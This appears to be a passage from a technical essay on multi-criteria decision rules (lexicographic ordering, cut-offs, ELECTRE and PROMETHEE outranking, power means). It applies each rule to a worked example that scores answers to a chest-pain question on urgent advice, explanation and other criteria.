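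Other writers describe versions without the random draw. In Thaler and Sunstein's *Nudge*, the chooser starts with the most important aspect. In the Department for Communities and Local Government's version, the chooser starts with the criterion likely to eliminate the most options. With cut-offs of 0.6, the two versions give different winners in the chest-pain example. The first starts with urgent advice, which removes A, and explanation then removes B, leaving C. The second starts with completeness, which removes both B and C, so A wins before anyone checks its urgent advice. A conjunctive rule avoids this problem because it applies every cut-off, whatever the order.

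### How people choose

Morton and Fasolo (2009), in *Behavioural decision theory for multi-criteria decision analysis*, report that people often resort to simple rules, such as lexicographic ones, that don't require trade-offs. It is harder to establish how closely people follow any particular rule.

Tversky tested his semiorder with five gambles. From the first to the last, the prize fell from $5.00 to $4.00 in equal steps, while the chance of winning rose from 7/24 to 11/24. Students saw the prize as a number and the chance of winning as the black part of a disc, so small differences in probability were hard to see. He expected them to choose between neighbouring gambles by the prize and between distant ones by the chance of winning. From 18 Harvard students, he selected eight whose early choices suggested this pattern, and each then chose between every pair 20 times over five weeks. Six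 of the eight made cyclical choices, and the result was statistically significant for five. One student took the larger prize in 75% to 85% of the choices between neighbours, but chose the first gamble over the last only 15% of the time.

In a second experiment, 15 selected students chose between college applicants, and about 31% of the triples of choices formed cycles. The best-fitting model without stable cycles predicted 20%, and the semiorder predicted 30%. None of the students had noticed their cycles. Because Tversky selected the participants and designed the options to produce cycles, the experiments show that cycles can occur but not that they are common.

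Even that conclusion is disputed. Regenwetter, Dana and Davis-Stober re-examined his data in *Transitivity of Preferences* and argue that unambiguous evidence of cyclical preferences is lacking. Regenwetter summarises the choices as consistent with preferences that vary but never form a cycle at any one time. Suppose a person ranks three options as X, Y, Z on a third of occasions, as Y, Z, X on another third, and as Z, X, Y on the rest. This person will choose X over Y two-thirds of the time, and likewise Y over Z and Z over X, although each ranking is consistent. Birnbaum (2010) used new tests on choices between gambles and found that few people's answers fitted any lexicographic semiorder.

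People can also weigh several criteria quickly. In *Fast and effective*, 26 participants chose between two job candidates rated on three to five criteria with stated weights. They took about 1.5 seconds per choice and were right about 86% of the time. The researchers classified 59% of participants as using a weighted sum and 29% as using take-the-best, a lexicographic rule.

Feedback changes the rule people use. *One-Reason Decision Making* (Gigerenzer, Martignon and colleagues, 2008) describes a study by Jörg Rieskamp and Philipp Otto in which participants judged which of two companies was more creditworthy. Take-the-best gave the correct answer about 90% of the time for one group, and a weighted sum did so for the other. Choices consistent with take-the-best became more frequent in the first group and less frequent in the second.

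Tversky considered freedom from cycles one of the most compelling principles of rational behaviour, but he doubted that breaking it was necessarily irrational. Comparing complicated options takes effort, and a rule that ignores small differences may approximate a person's real preferences well unless someone arranges the options to exploit it. In his example, a car buyer starts with a $2,089 model and accepts one accessory after another because each costs little. The buyer ends up with a $2,593 car and then realises that the accessories together are not worth the extra $504.

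### When one criterion predicts well

Keeney and Raiffa dismissed lexicographic ordering as "naively simple". Gigerenzer and Goldstein (1996) tested a version of it in *Reasoning the Fast and Frugal Way*. The task was to say which of two German cities has more inhabitants, using nine yes/no cues such as whether the city has a team in the top football league. A cue's validity is the share of correct answers it gives among the pairs where it favours one city, which is 0.87 for the football cue.

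Take-the-best works as follows:

1. If the person recognises only one of the cities, choose that one. If neither is familiar, guess.
2. Otherwise, look up the cue with the highest validity.
3. If one city has a "yes" on this cue and the other does not, choose the city with the "yes" and stop.
4. If not, go to the next cue. If no cues are left, guess.

The researchers simulated people who recognised anywhere from none to all of the 83 largest cities and knew between 0% and 100% of the facts about those they recognised. They tested each simulated person on all 3,403 pairs of cities. Averaged over the levels of knowledge from 10% upwards, take-the-best was right 65.8% of the time and multiple regression 65.7%. With all the facts about recognised cities available, take-the-best scored 69.1% and regression 69.4%. Take-the-best looked up 5.9 pieces of information on average, while the methods that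 combined cues used all 20. Two linear models did worse, at about 62%, but only because they sometimes chose an unfamiliar city over a familiar one, and they caught up when the researchers added the recognition step to them.

One set of cities is a narrow test, and the regression used the actual populations to set its weights. Gigerenzer and colleagues compared the methods on 20 problems, including house prices, homelessness and school drop-out rates. Each method learned from half of the cases and then predicted the other half. Regression fitted the first half best, but take-the-best predicted the second half more accurately on average, using fewer than a third of the cues. They argue that regression must estimate many weights and so fits chance patterns in a small sample, while the most valid cues tend to stay valid in new cases. Only a complex Bayesian network did better than take-the-best,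 by up to three percentage points.

Take-the-best still makes mistakes that more information could prevent. In the homelessness data, the best cue is rent control, with a validity of 0.90. New York had rent control and Chicago did not, so the rule predicts more homelessness in New York. But Chicago had 6,618 homeless people per million, and New York had 5,024. When many weak cues are available, Gigerenzer and colleagues expect an equally weighted sum to do better, because later cues can correct the errors of earlier ones.

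With pass/fail criteria, a weighted sum follows a priority order if its weights fall steeply enough, as 8, 4, 2 and 1 do. Only four of the 20 problems had such weights. The two methods still often agree closely, as Şimşek found across 51 data sets in *Linear Decision Rule as Aspiration for Simple Decision Heuristics*. On average, only 17% of the fitted linear models had weights that fell steeply enough. Yet the lexicographic rule's median accuracy was 100% of the linear rule's with yes/no cues and 96% with numerical cues, where the worst result was 51%.

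The main reason is a weaker form of dominance. Suppose one pile of money has six dollar coins, four fifty-cent coins and two ten-cent coins, and another has three, five and one. The first pile does not dominate, because it has fewer fifty-cent coins. But it has more dollar coins, more coins worth at least fifty cents, and more coins altogether, so it must be worth more. Similarly, if an option's running total stays ahead as scores are added from the most important criterion to the least, that option wins under any positive weights that decrease in that order. Şimşek found this relation in a median of 89% of pairs with yes/no cues and 62% with numerical ones. B does not have this relation to A. Its running total leads by 0.7 after urgent advice and by 0.2 after explanation, but trails by 0.5 after completeness, and the lexicographic rule and the original weighted sum disagree about which answer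 is better.

These studies measure prediction, which differs from preference. The cues for a city's population matter only as evidence of that population, so ignoring most of them does no harm if the answer is right. In the chest-pain example, a clear explanation is valuable in itself, so a rule that ignores it loses something even when it picks the answer with the best urgent advice.

Gigerenzer and Goldstein also argue that people refuse to put a price on some things. If one way out of financial trouble involves killing someone, no sum of money may make up for it. This example supports a prohibition, which a floor can express, more than it supports a full priority order. Under a strict order with safety first, the slightest reduction in risk would outweigh every other consideration.

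### Screening, then scoring

Many decisions combine the two approaches, using cut-offs to remove unacceptable options and a weighted sum to rank the rest. Thaler and Sunstein describe someone looking for a home who rules out places with a commute of over thirty minutes, a rent above $1,500 or a ban on dogs, and then weighs the finalists against each other. Similarly, the Department for Communities and Local Government's manual for officials suggests using conjunctive and disjunctive rules to shorten an initial list and record the reasons, then a weighted model for the later stages. It adds that lexicographic ordering and elimination by aspects have contributed little to public-sector practice.

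With a floor on urgent advice and the original weights for the survivors, the chest-pain example works out as follows.

| Floor on urgent advice | Answers that pass | Winner by weighted sum |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 or lower | A, B, C | A |
| Above 0.1, up to 0.6 | B, C | C |
| Above 0.6, up to 0.8 | B | B |
| Above 0.8 | None | None |

C wins for any floor in a range covering half the scale. Without a floor, it won only in a very narrow range of weights. People who disagree about the exact floor may therefore still agree on the answer. The weights still matter among the options that meet the floor, and a slightly higher weight on urgent advice still puts B ahead of C.

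A gain of 0.2 on explanation still makes up for a loss of 0.1 on urgent advice if the answer stays above the floor, but no gain on explanation can make up for falling below it.

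## Outranking: comparing options pair by pair

Cut-offs are applied to each option separately, whereas an analyst who uses an outranking method compares options two at a time. For each pair, the analyst tests the claim that one option is at least as good as the other. The criteria that support the claim must have enough combined weight, and the option must not be too much worse than the other on any single criterion. The pairwise findings do not always produce a ranking.

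### Why Roy's group left the weighted sum

The approach began in 1965 at SEMA, a European consultancy, where a team was using a weighted-sum procedure to help firms choose new activities. The team's engineers noticed serious drawbacks in the procedure and consulted Bernard Roy, who devised ELECTRE, from the French for "elimination and choice expressing the reality". The method became widely known only after Roy (1968) published it in *Classement et choix en présence de points de vue multiples*. Figueira, Mousseau and Roy (2005) recount this history in *ELECTRE Methods*.

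An example in a later survey, also called *ELECTRE Methods* (Figueira, Greco and colleagues, 2010), illustrates two common complaints about outranking. The example has two options, each scored out of 10 on four equally weighted criteria.

| Option | Criterion 1 | Criterion 2 | Criterion 3 | Criterion 4 | Weighted sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 9.5 | 9.5 | 8.1 | 5.4 | 8.125 |
| Second | 8.3 | 8.3 | 7.3 | 8.5 | 8.100 |

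The first option wins because its modest leads on three criteria outweigh its deficit of 3.1 on the fourth. The second option would come first if it scored 7.5 instead of 7.3 on the third criterion, a difference few people could measure reliably.

Another complaint is that a weighted sum requires the size of the difference between ratings, but people often rate things like noise or beauty only as poor, fair or good, without specifying how much better "good" is than "fair". Roy wanted a method that could work with the order alone.

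### ELECTRE I: a majority and a veto

Write $x_j(a)$ for the score of option $a$ on criterion $j$, and let the weights add up to 1. The concordance index is the total weight of the criteria on which $a$ is at least as good as $b$:

$$c(a,b)=\sum_{j:\;x_j(a)\,\ge\,x_j(b)} w_j .$$

Option $a$ outranks option $b$ if it passes two tests:

$$c(a,b)\ge s \qquad\text{and}\qquad x_j(b)-x_j(a)\le v_j\ \text{ for every criterion } j.$$

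The number $s$ is the concordance cut-off, usually at least 0.5. A criterion on which $a$ is worse than $b$ is discordant, and its veto threshold $v_j$ is the largest deficit the analyst will tolerate on it. Roy's original version had a single limit for all criteria, so they had to share a scale. A variant called ELECTRE Iv introduced separate thresholds, but in *Decision-aid* Roy and Bouyssou include them in ELECTRE I itself. They also note that with a cut-off of 1, an option can outrank another only if it is at least as good on every criterion.

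The weights in this method work like votes, because an option that leads on a criterion gets that criterion's whole weight whether it leads by a little or a lot. Roy and Bouyssou stress that the weights are therefore not rates of exchange between criteria. Rescaling a criterion leaves the concordance index unchanged as long as the order of the scores stays the same. Switching from global to local scaling could therefore change the winner between answers A and B under the weighted sum, but not under this method. The analyst would still have to convert any veto threshold to the new scale.

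In the chest-pain example, A is better than B and C on every criterion except urgent advice, and C is better than B on the same criteria. The concordance index is 0.60 for each of these comparisons and 0.40 for each reverse comparison. With a cut-off of 0.55 and no veto, A outranks B and C, and C outranks B. The weighted sum gives the same order, and A still comes first even though it nearly omits the urgent advice.

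Now suppose urgent advice has a veto threshold of 0.4. A trails B by 0.7 and C by 0.5 on this criterion, so A no longer outranks either. C trails B by only 0.2, so it still outranks B. Neither B nor C outranks A, because each has a concordance index of only 0.40 against it. A is therefore incomparable with both rather than worse than them.

The distinction affects the final choice. ELECTRE I ends with a shortlist called the kernel. No option in the kernel outranks another, and for each option left out, at least one option in the kernel outranks it. Without the veto, the kernel contains only A. The veto prevents A from eliminating C, so the kernel contains both, and someone still has to choose between them. A floor of 0.5 on urgent advice would have removed A.

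The veto also depends on which answers are compared. If every answer scored 0.1 on urgent advice, none would score below another, and the veto would never apply. For this reason, Roy and Bouyssou distinguish a veto from a required minimum level. On pass/fail criteria, any veto threshold below 1 prevents an answer that fails from outranking one that passes, but two answers that both fail can still outrank each other.

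### What incomparability means

Two options are indifferent if each outranks the other, and incomparable if neither does. Incomparability is a lack of grounds for comparison, which is different from a tie. Here, A is incomparable with both B and C. If A were tied with both, B and C should also be tied with each other, but C outranks B. A small improvement would also normally break a tie, but raising A's explanation score from 0.9 to 1.0 leaves it incomparable with both answers.

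Two answers can also be incomparable because neither has enough weight on its side to reach the cut-off. Suppose the weight on urgent advice is $w$ and the other weights keep their proportions. If $w$ is at most 0.45 and there is no veto, A outranks B and C, and C outranks B. If $w$ is at least 0.55, all three results reverse. Between these values, the two sides have similar weight and no answer outranks any other under ELECTRE I. This range is wider than the one over which the weighted sum switches its winner from A to B, which runs from 0.434 to 0.442.

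Figueira and colleagues, who include Roy, regard this as a strength. They think an analyst should not assume that the decision-maker already has complete and stable preferences, so "I am unable to compare these two" is a legitimate answer. That answer is less useful to someone who has to act today and gets a shortlist of two very different options.

### Small differences and gradual vetoes: ELECTRE III

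Concordance alone would not have fixed the four-criterion example, because the first option leads on three of the four criteria and ELECTRE I also prefers it unless a veto applies. Setting two thresholds on each criterion limits the effect of small leads. A deficit is ignored up to the indifference threshold $q$ and counts in full above the preference threshold $p$. Between the two, the criterion's support for the trailing option falls linearly from its full weight to zero.

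In that example, Figueira and colleagues set $q$ to 1 and $p$ to 2. The second option trails by 0.8 on the third criterion, but this no longer counts against it because the gap is less than $q$. It trails by 1.2 on each of the first two criteria, which is between $q$ and $p$, so it still gets 80% of their weight. The second option's concordance index against the first is therefore 0.90 (the survey prints 0.80, an addition error), and the first option's index against the second is 0.75. At a cut-off of 0.80, the second option is now preferred. At 0.70, the two options are ranked as indifferent. With a veto threshold of 3 on the fourth criterion, the first option cannot outrank the second at any cut-off.

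ELECTRE III, a later method for ranking, uses these thresholds and makes the veto gradual. For each criterion, a discordance index $d_j(a,b)$ is 0 if the deficit of $a$ is at most $p_j$, 1 if it reaches $v_j$, and rises in a straight line in between. The credibility of the claim that $a$ outranks $b$ is

$$\sigma(a,b)=c(a,b)\prod_{j:\;d_j(a,b)>c(a,b)}\frac{1-d_j(a,b)}{1-c(a,b)} .$$

Opposition reduces credibility only if it is stronger than the overall support. A complete veto on one criterion reduces credibility to zero, whatever the other scores are.

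For the chest-pain answers, suppose every criterion has an indifference threshold of 0.1 and a preference threshold of 0.2, and urgent advice also has a veto threshold of 0.6.

| Claim | Concordance in ELECTRE I | Concordance with thresholds | Credibility |
|---|---|---|---|
| A outranks B | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0 |
| A outranks C | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.375 |
| B outranks A | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0.40 |
| C outranks A | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0.40 |
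| B outranks C | 0.40 | 0.65 | 0.65 |
| C outranks B | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.60 |

A trails C by 0.5 on urgent advice, three quarters of the way from 0.2 to 0.6, so the discordance index is 0.75 and the credibility falls from 0.60 to 0.375. The thresholds also give B slightly more support than C, because C leads by only 0.1 on clarity and tone, and those criteria now support B as well. ELECTRE III turns such figures into two rankings, one built from the top down and the other from the bottom up. It keeps only the preferences on which they agree, so some options can remain incomparable.

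Later researchers added further adjustments. One is for cases such as a reassuring tone, which is valuable only when the answer also tells the reader to seek help. The analyst can give tone less weight in an answer's favor when the other answer is much better on urgent advice. Another adjustment, by Roy and Roman Słowiński, lets a very large lead on one criterion increase that criterion's weight or weaken a veto from another. Both account for something a simple vote leaves out, but the second again lets exceptional strengths partly make up for a serious weakness.

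### PROMETHEE: from pairwise preferences to a score

PROMETHEE, which Jean-Pierre Brans introduced in the early 1980s, produces a number for each option. For each criterion, the analyst chooses a preference function $P_j$, which turns a lead of $d$ into a degree of preference between 0 and 1. The simplest is win/lose: any lead counts as 1. Another common choice ignores leads up to a threshold $q$, counts leads above a threshold $p$ as 1, and rises in a straight line between them. The preference for $a$ over $b$ is the weighted total

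$$\pi(a,b)=\sum_j w_j\,P_j\big(x_j(a)-x_j(b)\big),$$

and with $n$ options, the net flow of $a$ is its average advantage over the others:

$$\phi(a)=\frac{1}{n-1}\sum_{b\ne a}\big[\pi(a,b)-\pi(b,a)\big].$$

PROMETHEE II ranks options by net flow. With win/lose preferences, A is preferred to B and C by 0.60 to 0.40, and C is preferred to B by the same margin. The net flows are 0.2 for A, 0 for C and −0.2 for B, so A comes first again. The standard method has no veto to prevent this.

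If each degree of preference equals the size of the lead, $\pi(a,b)-\pi(b,a)$ is the difference between the two weighted sums, and PROMETHEE II gives the same ranking as the weighted sum. The choice of preference functions can therefore move the method from a majority vote to full compensation, and can change the winner even when the weights stay the same. Net flow allows compensation in either case, because it subtracts the weight of the criteria against an option from the weight of those in favour.

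| How leads count | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Win/lose on every criterion | 0.20 | −0.20 | 0.00 |
| By size on every criterion | 0.04 | −0.03 | −0.01 |
| Win/lose on urgent advice, by size on the rest | −0.12 | 0.19 | −0.07 |
| In full on urgent advice if above 0.4 and otherwise not at all, by size on the rest | −0.12 | −0.01 | 0.13 |

In *From Outranking Flow Scores to Linear Programs*, Flachs and De Smet (2026) could likewise put any option in an existing data set first by changing only the preference functions. This is an extreme case, because they allowed any function that never falls as one option's lead over another grows, and they recommend restricting the changes in practice. But it shows the limits of the usual robustness check, which varies the weights and keeps the preference functions fixed.

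PROMETHEE I can leave options incomparable. As *Dealing with Interaction Between Bipolar Multiple Criteria Preferences in PROMETHEE Methods* (2012) explains, it keeps an option's average preference over the others separate from their average preference over it. It ranks one option above another only if these two figures do not conflict. In the last row of the table, A has the highest average preference over the others, at 0.28, but the others' average preference over A is also the highest, at 0.40. A is therefore incomparable with B and C, while C is better than B, which matches the ELECTRE I result with the veto. The net flow subtracts the second figure from the first, which removes the conflict by giving A a single score of −0.12.

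### Cycles

Pairwise majorities can contradict each other. Suppose three options have these scores on three equally weighted criteria.

| Option | Criterion 1 | Criterion 2 | Criterion 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| X | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.5 |
| Y | 0.5 | 0.9 | 0.1 |
| Z | 0.1 | 0.5 | 0.9 |

X is better than Y on two criteria, Y is better than Z on two, and Z is better than X on two. With a cut-off of 0.55 and no veto, X outranks Y, Y outranks Z, and Z outranks X. This is Condorcet's paradox from voting theory, with criteria in place of voters. Figueira and colleagues cite William Gehrlein's calculation that the paradox has a 50% probability with 25 voters and 11 candidates. It occurs less often when the criteria tend to favour the same options.

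A higher cut-off prevents cycles but leaves more pairs incomparable. If no options tie on any criterion, each criterion can support at most $m-1$ of the $m$ steps in a cycle of $m$ options. The average concordance index around the cycle is therefore at most $(m-1)/m$, and a cut-off above that value rules the cycle out. For three options, the cut-off must exceed $2/3$. For the 16 responses per prompt in the experiments by Gunjal and colleagues, it would have to exceed 0.9375 to rule out every possible cycle.

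ELECTRE I treats all the options in a cycle as equally good. Figueira, Mousseau and Roy admit that this is open to criticism. A later version, ELECTRE IS, takes account of how robust each outranking is before grouping options.

Defenders of outranking also question whether preferences need to be free of cycles. They argue that cycles can arise from small differences that add up, as with the accessories in Tversky's car example, and from conflicting majorities like those above. But an analyst who has to recommend one of the three options still needs some other reason to choose it.

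### When a poor option changes the ranking

Adding an option can also change the order of two existing ones. Suppose a fourth answer, D, scores 0.3 on urgent advice, 0.3 on explanation, 0.2 on completeness, 0.4 on clarity and 0.3 on tone. B and C are better than D on every criterion, so nobody has a reason to choose D. Adding D still changes the net flows when preferences are win/lose.

| Answer | A, B and C only | With D | With D and an identical copy |
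|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| B | −0.20 | 0.20 | 0.40 |
| C | 0.00 | 0.33 | 0.50 |
| D | – | −0.73 | −0.55 |

Adding one poor answer moves C ahead of A, and adding a second moves B ahead of A too. B and C get full credit for beating D, but A loses to D on urgent advice. The direct comparisons among A, B and C have not changed, so the reversal comes from how the method combines comparisons into a ranking.

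In 2008, Wang and Triantaphyllou examined similar reversals in ELECTRE II and III. Figueira and colleagues reply that a method based on pairwise comparisons naturally depends on which options are present, and that a reversal is a sign that the comparison between the two options was not robust. They add that many real decisions involve a small, fixed set of options. They also argue that a stable ranking is not necessarily a good one, since a weighted sum can produce a stable ranking from scores whose differences have no meaning.

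The reply suits an analyst working with a decision-maker, who can notice a reversal and look into it. In the example, A's lead over C did depend on a vote of 0.60 to 0.40 that ignored a large gap on urgent advice. But D adds no information about whether A or C is the better answer, and a procedure that runs without supervision would use the new order. Fixed comparison levels and weighted sums on fixed scales both avoid the problem.

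### What an ordinal rule gives up

Critics long complained that outranking methods lacked the kind of theoretical foundations that additive models have. Bouyssou and Pirlot (2001), in *A characterization of strict concordance relations*, identify what distinguishes relations based on concordance. They start from a broad family of rules, including the weighted sum and the concordance test, that measure the difference between two options on each criterion and then combine these differences into an overall comparison. In all of these rules, the differences on a criterion have a consistent order from smallest to largest, and the difference between $a$ and $b$ is the opposite of the difference between $b$ and $a$.

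Concordance relations need only one more property, coarseness, which means that every difference that counts at all counts equally. There are therefore at most three cases on each criterion, and a veto adds at most two more, for one option being far ahead or far behind. An additive model can have up to 111 different differences on a criterion with 11 levels.

Bouyssou and Pirlot say that coarseness is not a principle that a reasonable person ought to accept. It only identifies what is special about these methods. The result therefore provides the foundations that outranking was said to lack, but no reason to prefer it. *Further results on concordance relations* (Bouyssou and Pirlot, 2006) refines the result for "at least as good as" relations, with conditions that do not overlap.

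Fishburn proved what happens if someone wants such a rule to produce a full ranking as well. His theorem has three conditions, and the preferences must cover every combination of levels on the criteria:

- The preferences are non-compensatory in the ordinal sense.
- They form a weak order, which is a complete ranking with ties allowed. Both preference and indifference are then transitive.
- Each criterion has at least three levels in strict order, so that one is better than a second and the second is better than a third.

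Under these conditions, the preferences must be lexicographic.

A small example shows why. Suppose two criteria have levels 0, 0.5 and 1 and balance exactly, so two options tie whenever each leads on one criterion. Then (0.5, 1) ties with (1, 0), and (1, 0) ties with (0, 0.5). Transitivity requires (0.5, 1) to tie with (0, 0.5), but (0.5, 1) is better on both criteria. So the two criteria cannot balance if the ranking is transitive, and one must always outweigh the other.

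Two lesser criteria also cannot combine to outweigh a greater one. Suppose criterion 1 outweighs each of criteria 2 and 3. Then (1, 0, 0) beats (0.5, 1, 0), which beats (0, 1, 1). By transitivity, (1, 0, 0) beats (0, 1, 1), so criterion 1 outweighs the other two together.

All three conditions matter. A plain count of passed checks can be ordinal and give a complete ranking without following a priority order because pass/fail criteria have only two levels. Transitive preference alone is not enough. Dominance is transitive and depends only on which criteria favour each option, but it leaves many pairs undecided. Fishburn gives another version that requires only strict preference to be transitive, but it adds the condition that options never tie overall if they differ on any criterion.

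Bouyssou and Pirlot obtain a weaker result, similar to Kenneth Arrow's impossibility theorem for voting, when strict preference is transitive but the ranking may be incomplete. Again assuming three ordered levels on each criterion, they show that some group of criteria must form an "oligarchy". An option is preferred if every criterion in the oligarchy favours it, and its rival cannot be preferred if even one does. The oligarchy contains only the top criterion under a lexicographic rule and every criterion under dominance.

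These theorems concern rules that must work for every possible combination of scores. A majority vote can still rank a particular short list without trouble, as it ranks A, C and B. But with graded scores, an ordinal rule can guarantee a complete and consistent ranking for every list only if it follows a strict priority order.

### One number per option

ELECTRE does not give each option a score, so Figueira and colleagues advise people who need scores to use a different kind of method. They know of no outranking method that assigns scores convincingly, and they think PROMETHEE's attempt is open to criticism. Part of the difficulty is logical, since converting outranking results into scores removes every cycle and every incomparability, including those a veto creates. If a veto only prevents A from outranking C, someone must still decide whether A should score higher or lower than C.

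Net flow makes that decision by averaging over the options present, so an answer's score can change when the other options change. ELECTRE TRI, a method for sorting options into ordered categories, instead compares each option with a fixed standard. Suppose an acceptable answer must outrank an imaginary one that scores 0.6 on urgent advice and 0.4 on everything else, using the earlier cut-off of 0.55 and veto threshold of 0.4. B and C pass, with concordance indices of 0.85 and 1. A's index of 0.60 also clears the cut-off, but A fails because it trails the standard by 0.5 on urgent advice, which exceeds the veto threshold.

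This is the "pessimistic" version of the procedure. The "optimistic" version rejects an answer only if the standard is strictly preferred to it. The standard has a concordance index of only 0.40 against A, so the two are incomparable and A is accepted. Anyone who wants the veto to exclude an option therefore needs the pessimistic version.

The verdict can be used as a score of 1 or 0, and adding more standards would give more levels. Each answer is compared with the same fixed standards, so neither cycles nor new options can affect the verdict. But with a fixed standard, the veto becomes an ordinary floor, because it rejects every answer that scores below 0.2 on urgent advice.

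## Between the sum and the minimum

A floor either rejects an answer or leaves its score unchanged. The weighted power mean limits compensation more gradually, because a further loss on a criterion lowers the overall score more when the score on that criterion is already low. The exponent $p$ sets how quickly this effect grows as the criterion's score falls.

### One family of rules

For positive scores and weights that add up to 1, the power mean is

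$$M_p=\Big(\sum_{j} w_j\,x_j^{\,p}\Big)^{1/p}.$$

At $p=1$ this is the weighted sum. As $p$ approaches 0, it approaches the geometric mean, which raises each score to the power of its weight and multiplies the results. At $p=-1$ it is the harmonic mean, or 1 divided by the weighted average of $1/x_j$. As $p$ approaches $-\infty$, the result approaches the minimum score. With their original weights, the chest-pain answers score as follows.

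| Rule | $p$ | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weighted sum | 1 | 0.61 | 0.56 | 0.58 |
| Power mean | 0.5 | 0.50 | 0.54 | 0.57 |
| Geometric mean | 0 | 0.38 | 0.52 | 0.57 |
| Harmonic mean | −1 | 0.22 | 0.49 | 0.57 |
| Minimum | −∞ | 0.10 | 0.30 | 0.50 |

C's total hardly changes until the last row because its scores are almost equal, while A loses nearly two-thirds of its total between the weighted sum and the harmonic mean. C overtakes A once $p$ drops below about 0.84, a small step from the sum, and stays first at every lower exponent. B overtakes A at about 0.71.

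The minimum does not use the weights. B gets 0.30 because of its completeness score, although completeness has a weight of only 0.15, and better urgent advice would not raise that result. Exponents above 1 instead reward uneven scores, and the result approaches the maximum as the exponent grows.

### How the rate of exchange rises

The derivative of the power mean with respect to one score is

$$\frac{\partial M_p}{\partial x_j}=w_j\,x_j^{\,p-1}M_p^{\,1-p}.$$

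Dividing this by the derivative for criterion $k$ cancels the last factor and leaves the marginal rate of substitution:

$$\mathrm{MRS}_{jk}=\frac{w_j}{w_k}\left(\frac{x_k}{x_j}\right)^{1-p}.$$

At $p=1$, the bracket disappears and the rate is the ratio of the weights. When $p<1$, the rate rises as $x_j$ falls. The next table gives the gain on explanation needed to offset a small loss on urgent advice, per unit lost.

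| Answer | Urgent advice | Explanation | Weighted sum | Geometric mean | Harmonic mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.1 | 0.9 | 2 | 18 | 162 |
| B | 0.8 | 0.4 | 2 | 1 | 0.5 |
| C | 0.6 | 0.6 | 2 | 2 | 2 |

In the row for B, urgent advice is the strongest criterion. The geometric mean therefore lets a smaller gain on another criterion offset a loss in urgent advice than the weighted sum does. The exchange rate with completeness, B's weakest criterion, falls from 2.67 to exactly 1. This side effect arises because a power mean with a low exponent protects whichever criterion scores badly, which may not be the most important one.

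For larger changes, what matters in the geometric mean is the ratio by which each score changes. Halving the score on urgent advice multiplies the total by $0.5^{0.4}$, and the explanation score would have to quadruple to restore the total. No answer in the example has an explanation score low enough to quadruple within the scale.

Under the geometric mean, a low score on one criterion also caps the total. An answer with 0.1 on urgent advice and full marks on everything else would score only 0.40, compared with 0.64 under the weighted sum. It would need at least 0.25 on urgent advice to match C. A partially compensatory rule can therefore exclude an answer much as a floor does when the answer is compared with a particular rival, but the minimum score required depends on how good that rival is.

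### Where zero lies

If an answer scores zero on any criterion with positive weight, its power mean is zero for every exponent of 0 or below, whatever its other scores. With an exponent above 0, the other scores can partly compensate. For example, at $p=0.5$, an answer with no urgent advice and full marks elsewhere still gets 0.36. Anyone who chooses the geometric mean ($p=0$) therefore lets a zero on any weighted criterion veto the answer, perhaps without meaning to.

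Small differences between scores near zero have a large effect on the geometric mean. If A's score on urgent advice were 0.01 instead of 0.1, its geometric mean would fall from 0.38 to 0.15, and at 0.001 it would be 0.06. Few judges could tell a 0.01 from a 0.001. The United Nations Development Programme (UNDP) faced this problem in its Gender Inequality Index, which uses geometric means, and recorded countries with no women in parliament as having 0.1%. Anand (2018), in *Recasting Human Development Measures*, asks why the UNDP did not choose 0.01% or another small number, since each choice gives a different result.

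Changing the scale can remove the veto. Suppose A leaves out urgent advice and the judge rates from 1 to 5 instead of from 0 to 1. A's ratings are 1, 4.6, 5, 4.6 and 5, with a geometric mean of 2.55. A weak answer rated 2 on every criterion gets 2.00 and loses to A. On the scale from 0 to 1, the same weak answer scores 0.25 on every criterion and beats A, which gets zero.

Local scaling does the reverse by adding unintended vetoes. It gives a zero to the worst answer on each criterion, so A gets zero for urgent advice and B gets zero for the other four criteria. Both then have a geometric mean of zero, and C wins with 0.41. B's explanation scored 0.4 on the original scale, which is mediocre but hardly disqualifying.

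Fleurbaey (2018), in *On Human Development Indicators*, argues that under rules at least as strict as the geometric mean, zero should mark a level so catastrophic that results on other criteria no longer matter. Omitting urgent advice entirely may be that serious, but poor tone surely isn't. An analyst who wants to use the geometric mean would therefore have to start the tone scale above zero or leave tone out of the product.

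### Subtracting a penalty for imbalance

Another approach keeps the average and subtracts something for unevenness. The Adjusted Mazziotta–Pareto Index, which Italy's official statisticians use, is

$$\mathrm{AMPI}=M-\frac{S^2}{M},$$

where $M$ is the mean of an option's scores and $S$ their standard deviation. With two criteria it equals the harmonic mean. The official version puts scores on a scale from 70 to 130, and this unusual choice affects the size of the penalty. If the mean and standard deviation use the chest-pain weights, A's 0.605 falls to 0.51 after conversion back from that scale. Applying the same formula directly to scores from 0 to 1 reduces it to 0.32. C comes first both times, with 0.57.

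On the shorter scale, the formula can lower an answer's overall score when the answer improves on one criterion, even though no other score changes. An answer that scores 0.1 on each of five equally weighted criteria gets 0.10 overall. If one of those scores rises to 1, the mean rises to 0.28, but the penalty rises from 0 to 0.46, so the overall score falls to −0.18.

The Multidimensional Synthesis Indicator allows more compensation when an option's average is high and less when it is low. Da Silva Vieira and colleagues list it among the ways to limit substitution between a country's needs. It suits the view that a gap does the most harm in poor countries, but it would penalize A only slightly. With equal weights, A's average is 0.78, and the indicator lowers it to 0.72, well above C's 0.56.

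Compromise programming measures each option's distance from an ideal. Martin and Mazzotta, who include it in their comparison, point out that its exponent also controls compensation. With an exponent of 2, an analyst multiplies each shortfall by its weight, squares the result and adds up the squares. If full marks are the ideal, the totals are 0.041 for B, 0.044 for C and 0.130 for A. The smallest total wins, so B comes first, whereas every power mean in the table with an exponent below 1 puts C first. The rankings differ because squaring the shortfalls emphasises how far an answer is from perfect, while a low power-mean exponent emphasises how close it is to zero. Omitting urgent advice completely would add only 0.16 to an answer's total, so the method does not automatically veto such an answer.

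### Weights on ranks and weights on sets

An ordered weighted average weights an option's scores by rank. The analyst sorts the scores from worst to best and applies the first weight to the worst score, the second to the next, and so on. Putting all the weight on the worst score gives the minimum, and equal weights give the ordinary mean. With a weight of 0.6 on the worst score and 0.1 on each of the others, C gets 0.53, A gets 0.44 and B gets 0.39.

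B comes last because this rule weights scores without regard to which criterion they belong to. B's 0.3 on completeness gets the same weight as A's 0.1 on urgent advice. That is reasonable when the criteria are equally important, such as the opinions of five reviewers, but unsuitable when one failure is much more serious than another.

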